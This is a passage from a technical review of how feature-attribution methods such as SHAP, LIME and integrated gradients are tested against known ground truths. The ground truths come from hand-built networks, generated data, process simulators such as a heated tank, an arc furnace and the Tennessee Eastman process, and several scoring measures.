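AGOP-IxG's lead may not mean that it explains the network better. Its filter pulls each gradient towards directions common to the whole dataset, which can bring the scores closer to the formula but make them less faithful to the network. An engineer studying the process might welcome that, but an auditor would not, because the filter could hide a network's real dependence on an irrelevant channel.

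Two older benchmarks avoid the assumption that the model has learned the formula. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) pasted objects such as dogs into photographs of scenes, then trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. To check what each network used, they tested both without the objects. The object network's accuracy fell to about 10%, which is chance for ten classes, while the scene network's rose slightly. An attribution method should therefore score the object's pixels higher for the object network than for the scene network. This requirement is weak because it doesn't specify how large either score should be, but it is based on the networks' measured behaviour.

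Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, computed the exact Shapley values of the trained model, which they could do because they knew the distribution of the inputs. On a nonlinear problem with moderately correlated inputs, the correlation with these values was 0.71 for LIME, 0.81 for SHAP and 0.93 for a variant called SHAPR. SHAPR did better than SHAP partly because Liu and colleagues took the observational form of the Shapley value as the truth, and that form, like SHAPR, allows for dependence between inputs.

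### Networks with weights set by hand

The most direct way to know what a network uses is to write its weights. Zhang and colleagues built an image classifier that counts pixels of certain colours and names the most common one. Its basic component is a detector for a single whole number $N$, made from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero:

$$I_{>i}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big), \qquad I_N(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_{>N-1}(x) - I_{>N}(x)\big)$$

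The first function is 1 when the whole number $x$ exceeds $i$ and 0 otherwise, so the second is 1 only when $x = N$. Three detectors recognise red, green and blue respectively, and later layers add up the matching pixels. The network has 17 layers and about 675,000 parameters. Every coloured pixel matters equally and the background does not matter, which gives an exact model ground truth.

DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks, found the relevant pixels but often got the signs of their scores wrong, giving positive and negative scores to neighbouring pixels of the same colour. In a furnace, a wrong sign would turn advice to raise a setting into advice to lower it. LIME failed the test with one program for dividing the image into regions and passed comfortably with another.

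Integrated gradients failed with a black baseline but passed when the baseline was the actual background, a dark grey that differs from black by less than 8% of the brightness scale. The baseline matters because the method multiplies by $x_i - x'_i$, the difference between the input and the baseline at pixel $i$. This factor is zero for every background pixel only when the baseline matches the background.

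Zhang and colleagues also used the same network to test fidelity checks that remove or insert inputs. They gave it a second mode in which unfamiliar colours produce erratic outputs, as can happen in trained networks. They then ranked the attribution methods by an insertion check and by a deletion check, and compared each ranking with the true one. The rank correlation fell from 0.42 in the well-behaved mode to 0.02 in the erratic mode for the insertion check, and from 0.61 to 0.47 for the deletion check.

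Tests on a hand-built network can only rule methods out. Zhang and colleagues say that passing their test does not establish that a method is faithful to other models, and that their network does not fully resemble a trained one.

*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) made the approach more systematic. Each hand-built network in this collection has one simple behaviour, much as a unit test in programming checks one behaviour of the code. For comparison, Lee and colleagues trained an ordinary network on the same data. The table shows the mean squared error of the attributions for four of these behaviours, first for the hand-built network and then for the trained one.

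| Method | Weighted sum | Cancellation | Switching weight | AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.000; 0.003 | 0.175; 0.060 | 0.000; 0.084 | 0.000; 0.044 |
| Input × gradient | 0.000; 0.006 | 0.175; 0.108 | 0.000; 0.124 | 0.094; 0.066 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.000; 0.001 | 0.055; 0.068 | 0.073; 0.074 | 0.010; 0.045 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.000; 0.002 | 0.470; 0.574 | 0.128; 0.131 | 0.355; 0.187 |
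| LIME (linear fit) | 0.000; 0.001 | 0.179; 0.253 | 0.099; 0.104 | 0.064; 0.072 |

In the cancellation unit, a switch $c$ cancels the effect of an input $x$. For example, $x = 1$ alone would add 1 to the output, but $c = 1$ brings it back to 0. Lee and colleagues compute the true attributions by setting the switch to zero first and then the input, which gives $-1$ for $c$ and $1$ for $x$. The hand-built network has zero gradient at $x = c = 1$, so the gradient methods assign zero to both. Shapley values average over both orders of removal, which gives $-\tfrac12$ for $c$ and $\tfrac12$ for $x$. Their squared error is a quarter of the gradient methods' error, not far from the ratio of about one third in the table.

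In the second interaction, the attributions depend heavily on the order in which inputs are removed. Let the output be $x$ when $c = 0$ and $3x$ when $c = 1$, and take $x = c = 1$. For this unit Lee and colleagues remove $x$ first, so $x$ gets all 3 and $c$ gets nothing. The Shapley values are 2 for $x$ and 1 for $c$, which are correct by their own definition, but the test counts them as errors. Even when the network is completely known, someone has to decide how to divide a joint effect.

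It also shows why the trained networks give different results. The function $x(1 + 2c)$ matches the hand-built network on every record, because $c$ is always 0 or 1. But integrated gradients also uses the gradients at values of $c$ between 0 and 1, and for this smooth function it assigns 2 to $x$ and 1 to $c$, as the Shapley value does. That would explain why its error rises from zero on the hand-built network to about that of Shapley value sampling on the trained networks.

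Kernel SHAP and Shapley value sampling estimate the same quantity, but on the AND unit the error is 0.355 for Kernel SHAP and 0.010 for Shapley value sampling. Lee and colleagues blame the linear model inside Kernel SHAP for the larger error. However, that linear fit returns exact Shapley values when it includes every subset of inputs, so the software more likely sampled too few subsets.

In another unit, some inputs add the same amount to every class score, as $x_2$ did in the two-class example above, so they cannot change the prediction and their correct attribution score is zero. DeepLIFT, which compares the activity inside a network with its activity at a baseline, had an error of 62.9 on the hand-built version. Lee and colleagues traced this to Captum, a widely used software library, which applied a normalisation step at the wrong layer. Correcting this reduced the error to zero. Plant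 engineers will usually rely on such libraries, and a small test with a known answer can catch this kind of fault before they use the method in a control room.

The known answers also need checking. One unit represents inputs whose zero value carries information, such as a heart rate of zero. Lee and colleagues say that such an input should ideally receive credit, but they compute its true score by replacing it with zero. This changes nothing when the input is already zero, so their answer gives it no credit.

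### Removing parts of generated inputs

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues obtain the model ground truth from a trained model by experiment. They change one part $S$ of the input and record what happens to the output:

$$g_S = f(x) - f(x \setminus S)$$

As with the fidelity checks, a changed input may be unlike anything in the training data. They avoid this problem by generating the data so that the changed inputs are also typical of it.

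The images are silhouettes of artificial birds with removable parts, such as the beak, wings and tail. The design comes from an earlier benchmark, FunnyBirds, whose training images include birds with parts missing. Each time series gives the distance from a central point to the bird's outline, measured along the outline, and has up to 1,251 values. A wing is removed from the series by removing it from the picture and tracing the outline again. The table data have three inputs on a grid of 100 levels, and the model predicts whether a weighted sum of sine curves exceeds 0.6. The intervention for the table data lowers one input by one level.

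Not all nine methods ran on every type of data. The scores below range from 0 to 1 and measure the overlap between the attribution and the true importances.

| Method | Images | Time series | Table data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | – | 0.636 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
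| RISE (random masks) | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |
| T-SHAP, sliding windows | – | 0.424 | – |
| T-SHAP, regions of interest | – | 0.386 | – |
| LORE (local rules) | – | – | 0.784 |

The gradient's 0.98 on table data owes much to the definition of the truth. Lowering an input by one level out of 100 changes the output by

$$f(x) - f(x - 0.01\,e_j) \approx 0.01\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(x),$$

which is the sensitivity times a constant. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and Kernel SHAP measure contributions from a baseline of zero, a different quantity. In the images the intervention removes a whole wing or tail, and there the gradient has no such advantage.

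Kernel SHAP scored near zero on time series because it treated each of the 1,251 time steps as a separate input, although neighbouring steps belong to the same part of the bird. T-SHAP, which scores stretches of the series, did far better. Kernel SHAP would have the same problem with an hour of readings from a plant sensor if it scored each second separately.

### What one-at-a-time removal misses

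When inputs act together, the effects of changing them one at a time add up to a misleading total. For example, suppose two thermocouples feed two alarms, with $x_i = 1$ if reading $i$ is too hot. One alarm sounds only if both readings are too hot, $f = x_1 \text{ AND } x_2$, and the other sounds if either is, $f = x_1 \text{ OR } x_2$. When both readings are too hot, both alarms sound.

| | Remove $x_1$; remove $x_2$ | Add $x_1$ alone; add $x_2$ alone | Shapley values |
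|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1; 1 | 0; 0 | ½; ½ |
| OR | 0; 0 | 1; 1 | ½; ½ |

Removing either reading turns off the AND alarm, so each reading scores 1 and the scores sum to 2, although the output rose only from 0 to 1. For the OR alarm, on which the fidelity checks also fail, each reading scores 0 because the other keeps the alarm on, so the alarm appears to have no cause. Starting with no hot readings and adding each one on its own reverses the scores, giving each reading 0 for the AND alarm and 1 for the OR alarm. The Shapley value averages the two results, so it gives each reading 0.5 in both cases.

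The zeros for the OR alarm are correct, but they mean only that the alarm would still have sounded if just one of the readings had been normal. They don't help someone looking for the hot spot, and a benchmark that treats them as the truth would penalise a method for pointing to either thermocouple.

Removing inputs can also miss the cause for AND. If only $x_1$ is hot, the alarm is off, and removing $x_1$ or $x_2$ leaves it off, so both score 0, even though the normal reading $x_2$ keeps the alarm silent. For these two functions, Lee and colleagues instead count how many inputs would have to flip to change the output and divide the credit among those. Their rule gives both readings equal credit when both are hot and gives $x_2$ all the credit when only $x_1$ is hot.

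The remedy for generated data is to remove parts together as well as one at a time. Removing both readings gives $g_{12} = 1$ for either alarm, and the difference $g_{12} - g_1 - g_2$ shows the interaction, which is $-1$ for AND and $+1$ for OR. A bird with six parts has only 64 combinations, so it would be practical to test them all and compute exact Shapley values.

### SHAP, LIME and gradients across the tests

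Nearly every method works well on a weighted sum, provided the model has learned one. All the errors in Lee and colleagues' linear unit are 0.006 or less, and on a linear problem with independent inputs, Liu and colleagues found that most methods had similar scores, above 0.9 on a correlation-based check. LIME tends to do worse when inputs interact or correlate. It came last on Katakam's nonlinear problems and on Miró-Nicolau and colleagues' tabular data, and in Liu and colleagues' experiments its score fell by as much as 90% when the inputs were almost perfectly correlated. Settings such as the baseline for integrated gradients, the regions for LIME and the number of samples for Kernel SHAP can matter as much as the choice of method.

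The relative performance of SHAP and the gradient methods varies between tests. SHAP beat integrated gradients on all three of Katakam's problems but did slightly worse on Miró-Nicolau and colleagues' tabular data. In XAI-Units, the best method varied from unit to unit. The plain gradient was nearly perfect in one test and poor in another by the same researchers. Much of this variation arises because the tests define the correct answer differently, so a ranking that pools their results would mean little.

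*Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, 2026) uses simulations to compare two tabular foundation models with three kinds of boosted trees and an elastic net. Tabular foundation models are pretrained networks that predict from a table of labelled examples without further training. The study applies the same importance measures to every model, in up to 48 settings with 50 repetitions each, so the choice of measure cannot explain why one model does better than another. It covers importance over a whole population and does not test LIME, gradients or SHAP scores for single predictions. It also does not separate errors of the fitted models from errors in estimating importance. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen warn that some of the foundation models' lead may come from the refitting procedure, because the boosted trees kept the settings tuned for the full set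 of inputs.

One measure of an input's importance is how much the prediction error grows when the input is dropped and the model is fitted again. On linear formulas, the resulting rankings of the relevant inputs correlated with the truth at 0.93 for the elastic net and 0.92 to 0.93 for the foundation models. On formulas made only of products, the correlations were 0.73 to 0.76 for the foundation models, 0.65 to 0.71 for the boosted trees and $-0.08$ for the elastic net, which cannot represent a product. However, in one setting with product-only formulas and many strongly correlated inputs, the boosted trees identified 75% of the relevant inputs, compared with 57% and 67% for the foundation models.

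Yasenov and Adams-Cohen also distinguish several definitions of importance, which can give different results for the same input, as they did for the AND alarm. Suppose the target is $x_1x_2$ plus noise, with independent inputs of mean 0 and variance 1. Neither input predicts anything alone, but dropping either one from the full model loses all the explained variance. The Shapley value gives each input half of that variance.

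If the steelworks compared attribution methods on a single fitted network, the results would depend partly on that network. It could find out how much, with little extra work, by fitting a second type of model to the same formula data and repeating the comparison.

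## Process simulators that yield their own sensitivities

The formulas and hand-built networks above compute an output from inputs in a single pass. A furnace's state, however, depends on its past, so the melt is hot now because the arc has been on for an hour. A simulator reproduces this by repeatedly calculating the plant's state from its state a moment earlier. The process ground truth is then the derivative of a later state with respect to an input, and it depends on choices that a one-step formula does not require.

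### A heated tank

Take a tank of water with an electric heater. In every time step a tenth of the water drains away, the same amount flows in, and the contents mix completely. If $T$ is the temperature of the tank in degrees, $T_{\text{in}}$ that of the inflow and $Q$ the heater's power in kilowatts, a simple simulator is

$$T_{k+1} = 0.9\,T_k + 0.1\,T_{\text{in}} + 0.02\,Q$$

One extra kilowatt raises the temperature by 0.02 degrees after the first step. If it stays on, the second step adds another 0.02 while nine tenths of the first gain remain, which makes 0.038. After $n$ steps the sensitivities are

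$$\frac{\partial T_n}{\partial T_0} = 0.9^n, \qquad \frac{\partial T_n}{\partial T_{\text{in}}} = 1 - 0.9^n, \qquad \frac{\partial T_n}{\partial Q} = 0.2\,(1 - 0.9^n)$$

| Horizon | Starting temperature | Inflow temperature | Heating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 10 steps | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| Steady state | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |

For the first six steps, a one-degree change in starting temperature has a larger effect than a one-degree change in inflow temperature, and from the seventh step on it has a smaller effect. The true importance of an input therefore depends on the horizon, which has to match the learned model's forecast horizon. If an engineer scored attributions for a ten-step forecast against the steady-state sensitivities, the attribution for heating would show an error of 0.07 even if the model and the attribution were both perfect.

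The figure of 0.13 also assumes that the extra kilowatt stays on for all ten steps. An extra kilowatt in the first step alone would add 0.008 degrees by the end, and one in the last step alone would add 0.02. A model that receives the power at each step as a separate input has ten small true sensitivities, which add up to 0.13. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026), a survey of explanation methods for models of simulators, still lists dynamical systems among the open challenges.

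### Finite differences and automatic differentiation

Simple algebra is enough for the tank, but not for a furnace with several zones and dozens of reactions. The easiest alternative is finite differences, which Katakam used for the nonlinear formulas. They work without access to the simulator's code, but they take two runs per input, one with the input slightly higher and one with it slightly lower. Six furnace settings therefore need twelve extra runs for every state in the dataset.

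The size of the change is hard to choose. A large change measures the average slope over a wide range instead of the slope at the point. With a small one, the simulator's own error can be larger than the difference between the two runs. *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024), a review, calls this the stepsize dilemma and notes that a numerical solver's error is usually much larger than the computer's rounding error. Suppose the tank's simulator can be wrong by ±0.001 degrees. With a change of 0.01 kilowatts up and down, the estimated sensitivity could be off by 0.1, almost as much as the true value of 0.13. With 10 kilowatts, it could be off by only 0.0001. The tank is linear, so the larger change does no harm there, but it might in a furnace.

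In a master's thesis at ETH Zürich, *Model-Agnostic Machine Learning Explainability for Regression Tasks in Physical Systems*, Grosche (2021) tested SHAP and LIME against finite-difference derivatives, taken as the true answer. The derivatives came from a simulated Duffing oscillator, a damped mass driven back and forth on a spring whose stiffness varies with its displacement. Grosche tried a range of step sizes at three random points. The derivative changed drastically at large steps and became unreliable at very small ones, so Grosche chose 0.001, on inputs scaled to between 0 and 1. Grosche also applied SHAP and LIME directly to the simulator, which removes the model's error and leaves only the method's. Adding highly correlated inputs affected the explanations of the trained networks but not those of the simulator, which suggests that the harm arose during training.

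One of the oscillator's configurations also shows that a derivative can miss a large effect of an input. With strong damping, the mass settles on one side or the other, depending mainly on where it starts. The derivative of its settled position with respect to its starting position is nevertheless close to zero almost everywhere, because a slightly different start would hardly have changed where it settled.

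Automatic differentiation needs no step size. The software breaks the program down into elementary operations, whose derivatives it knows, and combines them by the chain rule. For the tank, it can carry the sensitivity $s_k$ to heating along with the temperature and update both at every step:

$$s_{k+1} = 0.9\,s_k + 0.02, \qquad s_0 = 0$$

After ten steps $s$ is 0.13. Shu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Physics, Different Gradients*, give the general rule for a state $u$ and inputs $\theta$:

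$$\frac{du_n}{d\theta} = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} A_{n-1} A_{n-2} \cdots A_{t+1} B_t$$

Here $A_t$ is the derivative of step $t$ with respect to the state, and $B_t$ is its derivative with respect to the inputs. In the tank, $A_t$ is 0.9 and the heating entry of $B_t$ is 0.02.

Evaluating the product forwards in time, as above, needs no record of past states, but the computation grows with the number of inputs. Working backwards from the output gives the derivatives for all inputs in one sweep, and the amount of computation does not depend on how many inputs there are. However, the program must store the states it passed through or recompute them. With six constant settings, either direction is practical. If each setting has its own value at each of a thousand steps, there are 6,000 inputs, and only the backward sweep is practical.

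### Exact for the program, not for the physics

As Shu and colleagues stress, automatic differentiation gives the exact derivative of the program that ran. That program may differ from the equations its author had in mind. Many simulators find each new state by repeatedly improving a guess, and stop early to save time. One can differentiate either the calculation that took place or the equation it was meant to solve. Shu and colleagues compared the two on a simulated chain of 24 masses joined by stiff springs. When the solver made ten or fewer passes per time step, the two derivatives pointed in almost unrelated directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.1 to 0.3, where 1 means the same direction.

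In a test of attribution methods, the data come from the unfinished calculation, but the engineer cares about the equation. Letting the solver run until the calculation's derivative agrees with the derivative of the equation's solution resolves this mismatch. Shu and colleagues warn that a nearly correct state does not guarantee a nearly correct derivative, so the check has to include the derivative.

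A badly chosen time step can ruin both the simulated temperatures and their sensitivities. The factor 0.9 in the tank is $1 - 0.1$, where 0.1 is the fraction of water replaced per step. If a programmer made the steps 21 times longer without changing the method, the factor would become $1 - 2.1 = -1.1$. The simulated temperature would then swing between too hot and too cold, further each time. After 50 such steps, its sensitivity to the starting temperature would be $1.1^{50}$, or about 117, although in a real tank the starting temperature would have stopped having a noticeable effect long before. Automatic differentiation would return 117 without warning. The temperatures would also become absurd, so such runs are easy to find and remove.

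### Valves and trips

Plants contain many parts that are either on or off. Suppose the tank and its inflow both start at 50 degrees, and a safety device switches the heater off for the remaining steps if the tank has reached 60 degrees after step 5. At 122 kilowatts, the tank is just under 60 degrees at the check, so the heater stays on and the temperature climbs to 65.9 degrees by step 10. At 123 kilowatts, the device switches the heater off, and the tank ends at 55.9 degrees.

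Automatic differentiation gives a sensitivity of 0.13 below the trip and 0.05 above it. Both values are correct and positive, yet one more kilowatt that crosses the trip lowers the final temperature by ten degrees. Finite differences detect the drop, but their estimate of the sensitivity depends on the step size. Around 122.1 kilowatts, a step of 1 kilowatt up and down gives $-4.9$, and a step of 0.01 gives $-500$.

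Gao, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Flipping the Coins*, treat the jump as a separate quantity. Their method restarts the simulator from the state just before the decision, sets the switch the other way, runs to the end and compares the two results. The total change between two settings is then the sum of the smooth changes and the jumps. For the tank, between 100 and 140 kilowatts:

$$T_{10}(140) - T_{10}(100) = \underbrace{3.7}_{\text{smooth change}} - \underbrace{10.0}_{\text{trip}} = -6.3$$

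Gao and colleagues developed this method to train simulators that contain neural networks, not to test attributions. On a detonation wave, a wave of depolarisation in brain tissue and a power-grid cascade in which overloaded lines trip, its error was lower than that of the best of twelve other methods by factors of 1.4 to 1.5. A test of attributions could use the same reruns to report both the sensitivity and the size of the jump as true answers near a switch.

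Switches do less harm if the simulator calculates the exact moment at which they act, because a small change in an input then moves that moment smoothly. *A Comparison of Automatic Differentiation and Continuous Sensitivity Analysis* (2018) still found that the standard sensitivity equations gave incorrect derivatives on one system with such an event, and recommended automatic differentiation through the code that handles the event. According to *Differentiable Parameter Optimization for DAEs with State-Dependent Events* (2026), such derivatives are valid only if a small change in the inputs does not alter the number or order of the events, and the state crosses the threshold rather than just touching it.

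An engineer could leave out the states where these conditions fail. But many trips guard a plant's safety limits, where correct explanations matter most.

### Open loop and closed loop

So far nothing has reacted to the tank's temperature except the safety device. Most plants have controllers that react all the time. Suppose a controller adjusts the heater so that the temperature stays at a target $T^*$. In the steady state $T = T_{\text{in}} + 0.2\,Q$, so the controller has to set

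$$Q = 5\,(T^* - T_{\text{in}})$$

If the inflow warms by one degree, the heater's power falls by 5 kilowatts and the tank's temperature does not change. A weaker controller that adds 20 kilowatts for every degree below the target lies in between:

| Effect of one more degree of inflow | No controller | Weak controller | Perfect controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| on the tank's temperature | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
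| on the heater's power | 0 | −4 | −5 |

The tank is in open loop without a controller and in closed loop with one, so the same tank has several true answers. A designer can use the open-loop answer to see what the inflow does to the tank, while an operator can use the closed-loop answer to predict what will happen in the running plant. Heating is an input in open loop, but in closed loop the inflow and the target determine it, and those two are the only things anyone can set.

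The plant's records contain only closed-loop behaviour. Under a perfect controller the temperature never varies, so a model trained to predict it can learn nothing about how the inflow or the heater affects it. A steelworks that scored the model's attributions against open-loop sensitivities would blame the attribution method for missing effects that were absent from the data.

The closed-loop answer holds only within the controller's range. If the heater's maximum is 100 kilowatts and the target is 40 degrees, the heater can hold the target only while the inflow is at least 20 degrees. Below that, the tank cools by one degree for each degree the inflow cools, so the true sensitivity jumps from 0 to 1.

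### The arc furnace simulator

The most detailed industrial test of this kind comes from Kantz and colleagues at Graz University of Technology, the steelmaker voestalpine and the research centre K1-MET. They presented it at a machine-learning workshop in 2024 and reran the experiments for a revised version that September. They turned a furnace model that another group had published in 2023 into a Python module that PyTorch, a neural-network library, can differentiate.

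The model divides the furnace into zones for gas, solid metal, liquid metal, solid slag and liquid slag, and treats the roof and walls as separate parts. Kantz and colleagues ran it with sampled combinations of the six settings. At every tap they recorded the carbon content of the steel and, as auxiliary readings, the shares of silicon dioxide and iron oxide in the slag and the temperatures of the liquid slag and metal. PyTorch calculated the derivative of the output with respect to the settings, accumulated over the time steps.

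About a week of computing produced around 10,000 taps after outliers caused by numerical instability were removed. Taps from the same run resemble one another, so each run went entirely into either the training or the test data. A simpler check used a quadratic formula in two inputs, with 5,000 points and derivatives from the same software.

The simulated furnace is much closer to a plant than a formula is, but Kantz and colleagues simplified it. Each zone has a single temperature and composition, as the tank does. They restarted the simulation after every change of settings, so the data never show the furnace in transition between settings. They sampled the settings instead of letting a crew or controller choose them in response to the melt, so the true answer is an open-loop one. They had to remove unstable runs, but they do not say how many there were or whether they clustered at particular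 settings. If the unstable runs did cluster, the test provides little evidence about those settings.

The auxiliary readings cause a subtler problem, because they are results of the settings. In the tank, a model could predict the temperature after ten steps from the temperature after five:

$$T_{10} = 0.59\,T_5 + 0.41\,T_{\text{in}} + 0.08\,Q$$

This model's predictions are exactly right, but its sensitivity to heating is 0.08, while the simulator's is 0.13. The missing part of the effect passes through $T_5$, which the model treats as a separate input. Each of the furnace's data samples likewise contains both the melt temperature and the arc power. A model that uses both can predict the carbon perfectly and still give the arc power a smaller effect than the simulator's derivative does. Part of any gap between the attributions and the truth may therefore come from the choice of inputs, and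 a better model or attribution method would not remove that part.

### Known faults in the Tennessee Eastman process

In most research on explaining industrial alarms, the known answer is a fault that the researcher introduces into the simulator, rather than a computed sensitivity. The researcher then checks whether the explanation points to that fault. The standard simulator is the Tennessee Eastman process, which Downs and Vogel published in 1993. It imitates an Eastman Chemical Company plant where gases react to form two liquid products, and it includes a reactor, condenser, compressor, separator and stripper. The usual dataset has 52 variables, of which 41 are measurements and 11 are valve positions and other quantities that the controllers adjust.

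Users can choose among 20 faults, such as a change in cooling water temperature or a sticking valve. The original list gives the cause of five faults only as "unknown", though a later list describes four of these.

A known fault can be used to score an attribution method. *Root-cause Analysis for Time-series Anomalies via Spatiotemporal Graphical Modeling* (2018) ranks the variables by suspicion and counts how far down the list an engineer would have to go to reach the right one. But knowing the fault's location does not determine how much credit each of the other 51 variables deserves, and when a controller compensates for the fault, even the location can be hard to recover. If the inflow to the heated tank cools by 5 degrees, a perfect controller adds 25 kilowatts and the tank temperature does not change. An alarm can then respond only to the heater or the inflow. If nobody records the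 inflow temperature, the correct explanation of the alarm is the heater, even though the heater is working properly.

The same thing happens in the Tennessee Eastman process. In faults 4 and 11, cooling water enters the reactor at the wrong temperature. That temperature is not among the 52 variables, so attribution methods can at best identify variables closely related to it.

*Convolutional Neural Nets in Chemical Engineering* (2021) applied integrated gradients to a network that recognises these faults, ranking the 52 variables for each one. In *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes*, Gravanis, Kyriakou and colleagues (2026) compared integrated gradients with SHAP on a time-series network that identifies both faults discussed below with 99% accuracy. They averaged the scores over the first 100 samples after each fault began.

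For fault 11, SHAP and integrated gradients both identified the reactor temperature, the outlet temperature of the reactor's cooling water and the cooling-water valve, but SHAP ranked temperature first and integrated gradients ranked the valve first. When the plant lost its supply of reactant A, both methods identified the valve for that reactant. These are reasonable places to send someone to inspect, but the valves move because the controllers are responding to the fault.

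The methods disagreed about fault 8, a random variation in the composition of feed stream 4. SHAP scored the compressor's work and the outlet temperature of the separator's cooling water highest, while integrated gradients favored the outlet temperature of the reactor's cooling water and the reactor's cooling valve. Gravanis and colleagues thought SHAP might be more informative for this fault because its two top-scoring variables departed further from normal. They reasoned that variables near a fault should deviate most, since the control system absorbs the disturbance further away.

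That is a weak criterion, because a controller can remove the deviation at the fault itself, as it does in the tank where the cold water enters. *Knowledge-Graph-Guided Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Explainable Root Cause Analysis in Automotive HiL Validation* (2026) cites an earlier study of this process in which the variables with large deviations were often symptoms rather than causes. The scores can also be read differently. SHAP gave the stripper temperature a strongly negative score, the second largest in absolute value, and stream 4 enters the plant at the stripper, so a list of the highest positive scores leaves out the variable that may be closest to the fault.

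dos Santos, Rocha and Krohling (2025), in *Combining SHAP and Causal Analysis for Interpretable Fault Detection in Industrial Processes*, used SHAP to reduce the 52 variables to 10. A neural network kept its accuracy of 87.2% with the smaller set, and its balanced accuracy, which gives rare classes equal weight, rose from 65.0% to 71.1%. So the ten variables are certainly useful for detecting faults. To find out whether they are also causes, the researchers ran five algorithms that infer causal graphs from data. All five gave central roles to the cooling flows and the stripper, in line with SHAP and with process engineering knowledge.

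However, the algorithms were given only the ten variables that SHAP had already selected, so some of this agreement was inevitable. Their causal orders also differed: one put the flow out of the stripper at the start of the chain, and another put the flow of cooling water to the reactor there. Some of these graphs cannot contain loops, although a controller and the plant it controls form a loop.

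Both studies judged their explanations by what engineers know about the process and by whether different methods agreed. Neither computed a sensitivity, although the Tennessee Eastman process is a program and its users could do so. They could run it twice from the same state with the same random disturbances, making the fault slightly larger the second time, and measure how much each variable $x_i$ changes per unit of fault size $a$. For a detector $f$ that uses only the current readings, the chain rule then divides the alarm's response among the variables:

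$$\frac{df}{da} = \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{dx_i}{da}$$

Each term is the part of the response that reaches the detector through one variable. For the tank's alarm with no record of the inflow, only the heater's term is nonzero.

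## Scoring an attribution against the known answer

For every input at each state, the simulator supplies a true value and the attribution method supplies a score. A test has to turn the difference between these two lists into one number. There are many ways to do this, and the choice can change which method comes out best, even when everyone accepts the true answer.

### Units, scales and signs

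The ten-step sensitivities of the heated tank were 0.35 for the starting temperature, 0.65 for the inflow temperature and 0.13 per kilowatt for heating. Per watt, the heating sensitivity would be 0.00013, so ranking sensitivities with different units means little. The usual remedy is to multiply each sensitivity by the input's typical variation. If the starting temperature typically varies by 2 degrees, the inflow temperature by 1 degree and the heating by 20 kilowatts, the values become 0.70, 0.65 and 2.6 degrees, which moves heating from last place to first. Contributions don't need this step because they are all in the units of the output.

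Attribution programs define their scores differently. In an experiment on census data, Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, obtained SHAP values in units of probability, while LIME's weights were slopes per standard deviation of the input. Patel therefore compared the two only by rank, or after dividing each score by the sum of the absolute scores to convert it to a share. By default, LIME instead sorts each continuous input into four bins, and each weight describes the effect of being in a particular bin.

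Whoever designs the score must also decide whether to count the signs of the attributions. Katakam took absolute values before computing shares, so a method that got every sign wrong would not have been penalized for it. Discarding signs is acceptable if the engineer only needs to know which sensor to inspect, but not if an operator will use the attribution to decide whether to raise or lower a setting.

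### Five measures on one example

Suppose the carbon content of one tap departs from its usual value. The true contributions, in hundredths of a percentage point, are 4 from carbon injection, $-3$ from lance oxygen, 1 from arc power and 0 from the feed rate of solids. Write $\Phi$ for the attribution, $\Phi^*$ for the truth and $\delta_j$ for the difference between the two ranks of input $j$. Three common measures are

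$$\text{rank correlation} = 1 - \frac{6\sum_j \delta_j^2}{d(d^2-1)}, \qquad \text{cosine} = \frac{\Phi \cdot \Phi^*}{\|\Phi\|\,\|\Phi^*\|}, \qquad \text{squared error} = \frac1d \sum_j (\Phi_j - \Phi^*_j)^2$$

Two simpler scores cover only the most important inputs. The rank of the true feature is the position the attribution gives to the most important input, here carbon injection. Top-$k$ accuracy is the share of the $k$ most important inputs that are also among the attribution's top $k$. Ranks in the table use absolute values, as in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023).

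| Attribution | Rank of carbon injection | Top-2 accuracy | Rank correlation | Cosine | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8, −6, 2, 0): all doubled | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6.5 |
| (4, 3, 1, 0): one wrong sign | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 9 |
| (3, −4, 1, 0): top two swapped | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.5 |
| (4, 0, 1, −3): oxygen's credit given to the solids feed | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.65 | 4.5 |
| Chance level | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | depends on scale |

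Squared error penalizes doubling every score more than crediting an input that had no effect. This is fair to a method that claims to give amounts, but not to one that gives only relative importance. The rank-based measures give the first and second attributions the same score, even though the second would lead an operator to move the lance oxygen the wrong way. *OpenXAI* (2022), a collection of tests for explanations, includes a version of top-$k$ accuracy that counts an input only if its sign is also right. This lowers the second attribution's score from 1 to 0.5. Ranking the signed values instead of the absolute ones lowers its rank correlation to 0.4.

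The rank of the true feature is a suitable score for tests with a known fault, like those on the Tennessee Eastman process. Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024), in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, ranked the manipulated sensor or actuator for 156 manipulations of industrial data. However, very different results can have the same average rank. Nine cases at rank 1 and one at rank 41 average 5, as do ten cases at rank 5.

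Inputs with no true effect cause trouble for rank correlation, because they tie for last place and no attribution can put them in the right order. In Katakam's linear problem, 15 of the 20 inputs tie at zero. If tied inputs share an average rank, which is the usual treatment, an attribution without ties can reach at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{(20^3-20)-(15^3-15)}{20^3-20}} = 0.76$$

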